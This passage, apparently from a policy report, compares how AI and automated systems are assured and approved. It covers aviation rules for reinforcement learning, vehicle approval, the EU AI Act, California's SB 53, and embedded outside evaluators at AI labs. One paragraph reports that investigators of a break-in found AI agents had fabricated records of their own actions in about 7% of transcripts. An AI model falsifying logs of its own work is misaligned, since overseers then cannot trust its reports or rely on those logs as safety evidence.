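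Assurance 2.0 largely avoids this problem by having assessors judge whether any remaining doubt could change the decision. They still use statistics for claims that testers can measure, and rely on recorded judgement for the rest. Aviation regulators approve software in much the same way. A regulator can defend such a decision, but cannot honestly claim 95% confidence in the whole system.

Safety cases also go out of date. *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment* (Zhao) argues that a case written as a document cannot keep up with developers who release new models every week. It proposes linking each safety claim to a digital fingerprint of the exact model or data set the evidence concerns. When developers combine components, software works out which claims still hold and blocks a release that breaks the safety policy.

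This would help with the last row of the robot's table, but the rules for combining claims can be wrong. Zhao suggests using the lower score of two voting image classifiers as a conservative estimate of the pair's accuracy. If one is right on 80% of attacked images and the other on 60%, the estimate is 60%. But both may be right on only 40% of the images, and the wrong one may prevail when they disagree, so the pair could score as low as 40%.

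### How aviation treats reinforcement learning

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its first proposed rules on AI in November 2025. They cover supervised and unsupervised learning and leave reinforcement learning for later. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that public comments closed in March 2026 and that EASA had not published its responses by September. A second proposal will adapt the general rules to particular areas of aviation.

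EASA added reinforcement learning to its guidance in June 2026, in Proposed Issue 03 of its concept paper on AI. The proposal, open for comment until 12 August, also covers "advanced automation", in which the human user may be remote or absent (EASA, 2026). It is guidance about future rules, so meeting its objectives does not yet lead to certification.

*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, a June 2026 blog post, summarises the opening chapters of the 239-page paper. According to the post, EASA accepts that nobody can check every behaviour of a learned system and aims to bound and manage the uncertainty. An applicant first describes the conditions the system must handle and assesses its safety, security and ethical risks. The applicant must then show that the training data or scenarios were correct, complete and representative, and that the system copes with unfamiliar situations. EASA requires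 more evidence when a failure could cause more harm.

*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) describes EASA's technical demands, which include a measurable limit on how much worse a model may perform on new data, verification against a formal specification, and evidence that the model behaves stably under all operating conditions, including rare combinations of them. Finite testing alone cannot meet these demands when the range of possible inputs is large.

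The requirement for representative data is harder to meet with reinforcement learning, because a policy that flies an aircraft helps determine which situations it encounters. Evidence about the data must therefore cover the simulator and how the policy explored it, as in AMLAS-RL's third stage.

EASA also proposes to let applicants gather experience in "shadow operations", where the AI receives real data without being in control. These trials provide good evidence about a system that only recognises things, but weaker evidence about a policy, because the human pilot's actions determine what happens next. If the policy would have drifted slightly off course and then handled the unfamiliar position badly, a shadow trial would show the first small error but not its consequences.

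Under another proposal, EASA could lower the required level of assurance by one step if an AI system demonstrably makes operations safer overall, though never for the most catastrophic failures. This is sensible for a warning system that prevents accidents pilots now have, but it requires a reliable estimate of the benefit before the system enters service. EASA (2026) also told a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities that introducing AI "cannot lower safety expectations", which is compatible with the proposal only if the system delivers the expected benefit.

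A general-purpose agent would not qualify for certification under the concept paper. The paper covers AI built for specific jobs, including language models under strict limits, and states that artificial general intelligence "falls outside the boundaries of what can presently be certified".

The industry standard that engineers would use to meet such rules is unfinished. *WG-114 Artificial Intelligence*, the web page of the EUROCAE working group writing the standard in Europe, lists it as a draft, ED-324, with a target date of 31 December 2026. The American engineering body SAE will publish the same text as ARP6983. A separate analysis of the standard's gaps for reinforcement learning is also a draft, due on 30 June 2027. In the United States, the FAA has started with individual applications and intends to develop general rules from them. Neither approach yet gives developers of reinforcement-learning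 flight controllers a settled list of evidence to produce.

Researchers are preparing safety arguments for reinforcement learning systems. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control*, a teaching example, argues that controllers can understand the decisions of an agent that turns aircraft or changes their altitude in a simulator informed by more than 20 million flights. The agent's reward combines staying on route, keeping aircraft apart and avoiding excessive commands, so a safety argument would also have to show that good route-keeping can't make up for two aircraft passing too close together.

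### What automated vehicles need for approval

Vehicle regulators already accept safety arguments. Under UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping, an approval authority audits the manufacturer's safety analysis and development process and then has the car tested on tracks and roads. UN experts have also drafted a broader regulation on automated driving that requires a full safety case.

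The European Union's 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles require a similar audit and tests, plus reporting after approval. They also suggest a tolerated rate of one death per 10 million hours of operation, though a manufacturer may justify a different measure. Under the zero-failure rule, demonstrating that rate at 95% confidence would take 30 million hours without a death, or 750 million miles at 25 miles per hour, so the authority cannot be relying on test driving alone.

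Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The United States does not require federal approval before vehicles are sold. Manufacturers declare that their vehicles meet federal standards, which mostly concern equipment such as brakes and airbags. NHTSA can order a recall if it finds a defect. Some states, including California, require permits for driverless operation.

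### What the EU and California require of frontier AI

The EU AI Act has separate rules for the most capable general-purpose models, which it classes as posing "systemic risk". Article 55 requires their providers to evaluate the models, document attempts to make them misbehave, assess and reduce risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models from theft and attack. The Commission can later restrict a model or order its withdrawal, but a provider does not need a certificate before release.

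Providers can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice. It calls for independent outside evaluations, with exceptions for models similar to ones already shown to be safe and for providers that cannot find a qualified evaluator. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), providers must also assign four responsibilities for risk within the company: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. They must give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power. A safety case needs such people because someone has to accept its remaining uncertainty.

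Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" systems, such as AI that screens job applicants, to test them against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" suited to their purpose. Providers choose the thresholds, and for most of these systems they may also assess their compliance themselves. A provider could therefore satisfy the wording of Article 9 with a failure rate that the public would not accept.

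California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, relies on disclosure. Its main requirements apply to companies that train very large models and have annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish and follow a framework for assessing catastrophic risk. With each new model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state. Companies choose their own tests, and the law does not require them to use outside evaluators.

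*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains the reasoning behind a framework in which the state trusts companies to design their own safety practices, because they hold much of the technical expertise. Companies must disclose their evidence, and public bodies check their claims. The report presents the framework as a way to collect information for later policy, because acting too early could lock in bad rules and waiting could leave people exposed to serious harm. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks.

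Neither law sets a tolerated failure rate for frontier models. SB 53 defines a catastrophe partly as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. It covers any "foreseeable and material" risk of such an incident, but doesn't specify how probable a risk must be to count as material. Californian officials can penalise a company for breaking its published framework, but they have little to enforce if the framework contains few commitments.

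### Outside assessors inside the companies

Public bodies can verify a company's claims only if someone independent can see the evidence. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to its employees' and compared them to the examiners regulators station inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays.

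Placing assessors inside a company is a large improvement on giving them ten business days with a finished model. They can watch a model during training and look for abandoned test attempts, which a published report may leave out. But comparing them to bank examiners is too generous, because a bank cannot choose its examiner and the examiner's agency can order the bank to change what it does. METR has no legal powers and no right to stay if the company ends the arrangement.

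METR's earlier investigation of the Hugging Face break-in shows how much access matters. Jeffrey Depp, who opposes government licensing of AI, recounts it in *Certified Uncertain*. METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and reviewed about 1,300 transcripts, using roughly $400,000 of donated computing credits. They could not directly examine some of the infrastructure or the main model involved, and parts of the record were missing. They relied heavily on other AI agents to read the transcripts, and those agents sometimes made mistakes. In about 7% of the transcripts, the investigators found that agents had fabricated records of their own actions. A safety case that relied on such logs would need evidence that the agents could not write to them.

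### Approval before release, or disclosure and correction

*Affirmative safety* argues that companies with high-risk AI should have to show that they keep risks below acceptable thresholds before they proceed. Requiring approval would place that burden of proof on the companies. Under disclosure laws, the company that profits from a release also decides whether the evidence is good enough, and correction after release comes too late for the people harmed by the first failure.

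Depp replies that no finite set of tests can show how a changing system will behave with every user and tool, and that much about its safety can be learned only in use. He prefers the approach of drug manufacturers, who build quality into the process and keep checking it after production starts. He warns that compliance costs would protect large companies from smaller rivals, and that people would mistake a licence for a guarantee. A licence can also protect a company from lawsuits. In *Riegel v. Medtronic*, the US Supreme Court held that federal approval of a medical device barred injured patients from suing under state law over its approved design.

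Depp's legal warning is a good reason to write any licensing law carefully. As he argues, finite testing can't guarantee perfect safety, but a certificate with a tolerated failure rate doesn't require that guarantee. His drug example also supports the opposing view, because drug companies need approval before sale as well as checks on their production. He acknowledges that approval manages uncertainty but doesn't remove it.

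Doubts about testing can also lead to stricter rules. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues, 2025) criticises regulators for treating AI benchmarks like crash tests. Engineers know why a car that protects its passengers at one speed will also protect them at a lower speed, but no comparable theory connects a language model's test scores to its later behaviour. The paper concludes that high-risk uses should require human oversight, whereas Depp concludes that governments should not demand approval at all.

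US policy is closer to Depp's position. An executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary scheme in which the government can examine certain models for as long as 30 days before their developers share them with other trusted partners. It also disclaims any power to make developers obtain a licence.

Merrild, Terrenzi and colleagues (2026) propose a middle course in which an authority approves a system for one domain on evidence that outsiders can check, without waiting until somebody can explain the model's inner workings. The authority would then monitor the system in use and withdraw approval if the evidence no longer supported it.

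For the warehouse robot, such a licence could be simple. Suppose an authority allows ten robots to work 5,000 hours each in the first year and suspends the licence after a second close pass at speed. If the robots made close passes at exactly the permitted rate, the chance of suspension would be 9%. At ten times that rate, it would be 96%. The rule works because a close pass usually injures nobody and the owner can switch the robots off. It would not work for a model whose first serious failure could kill thousands of people or whose weights are already public.
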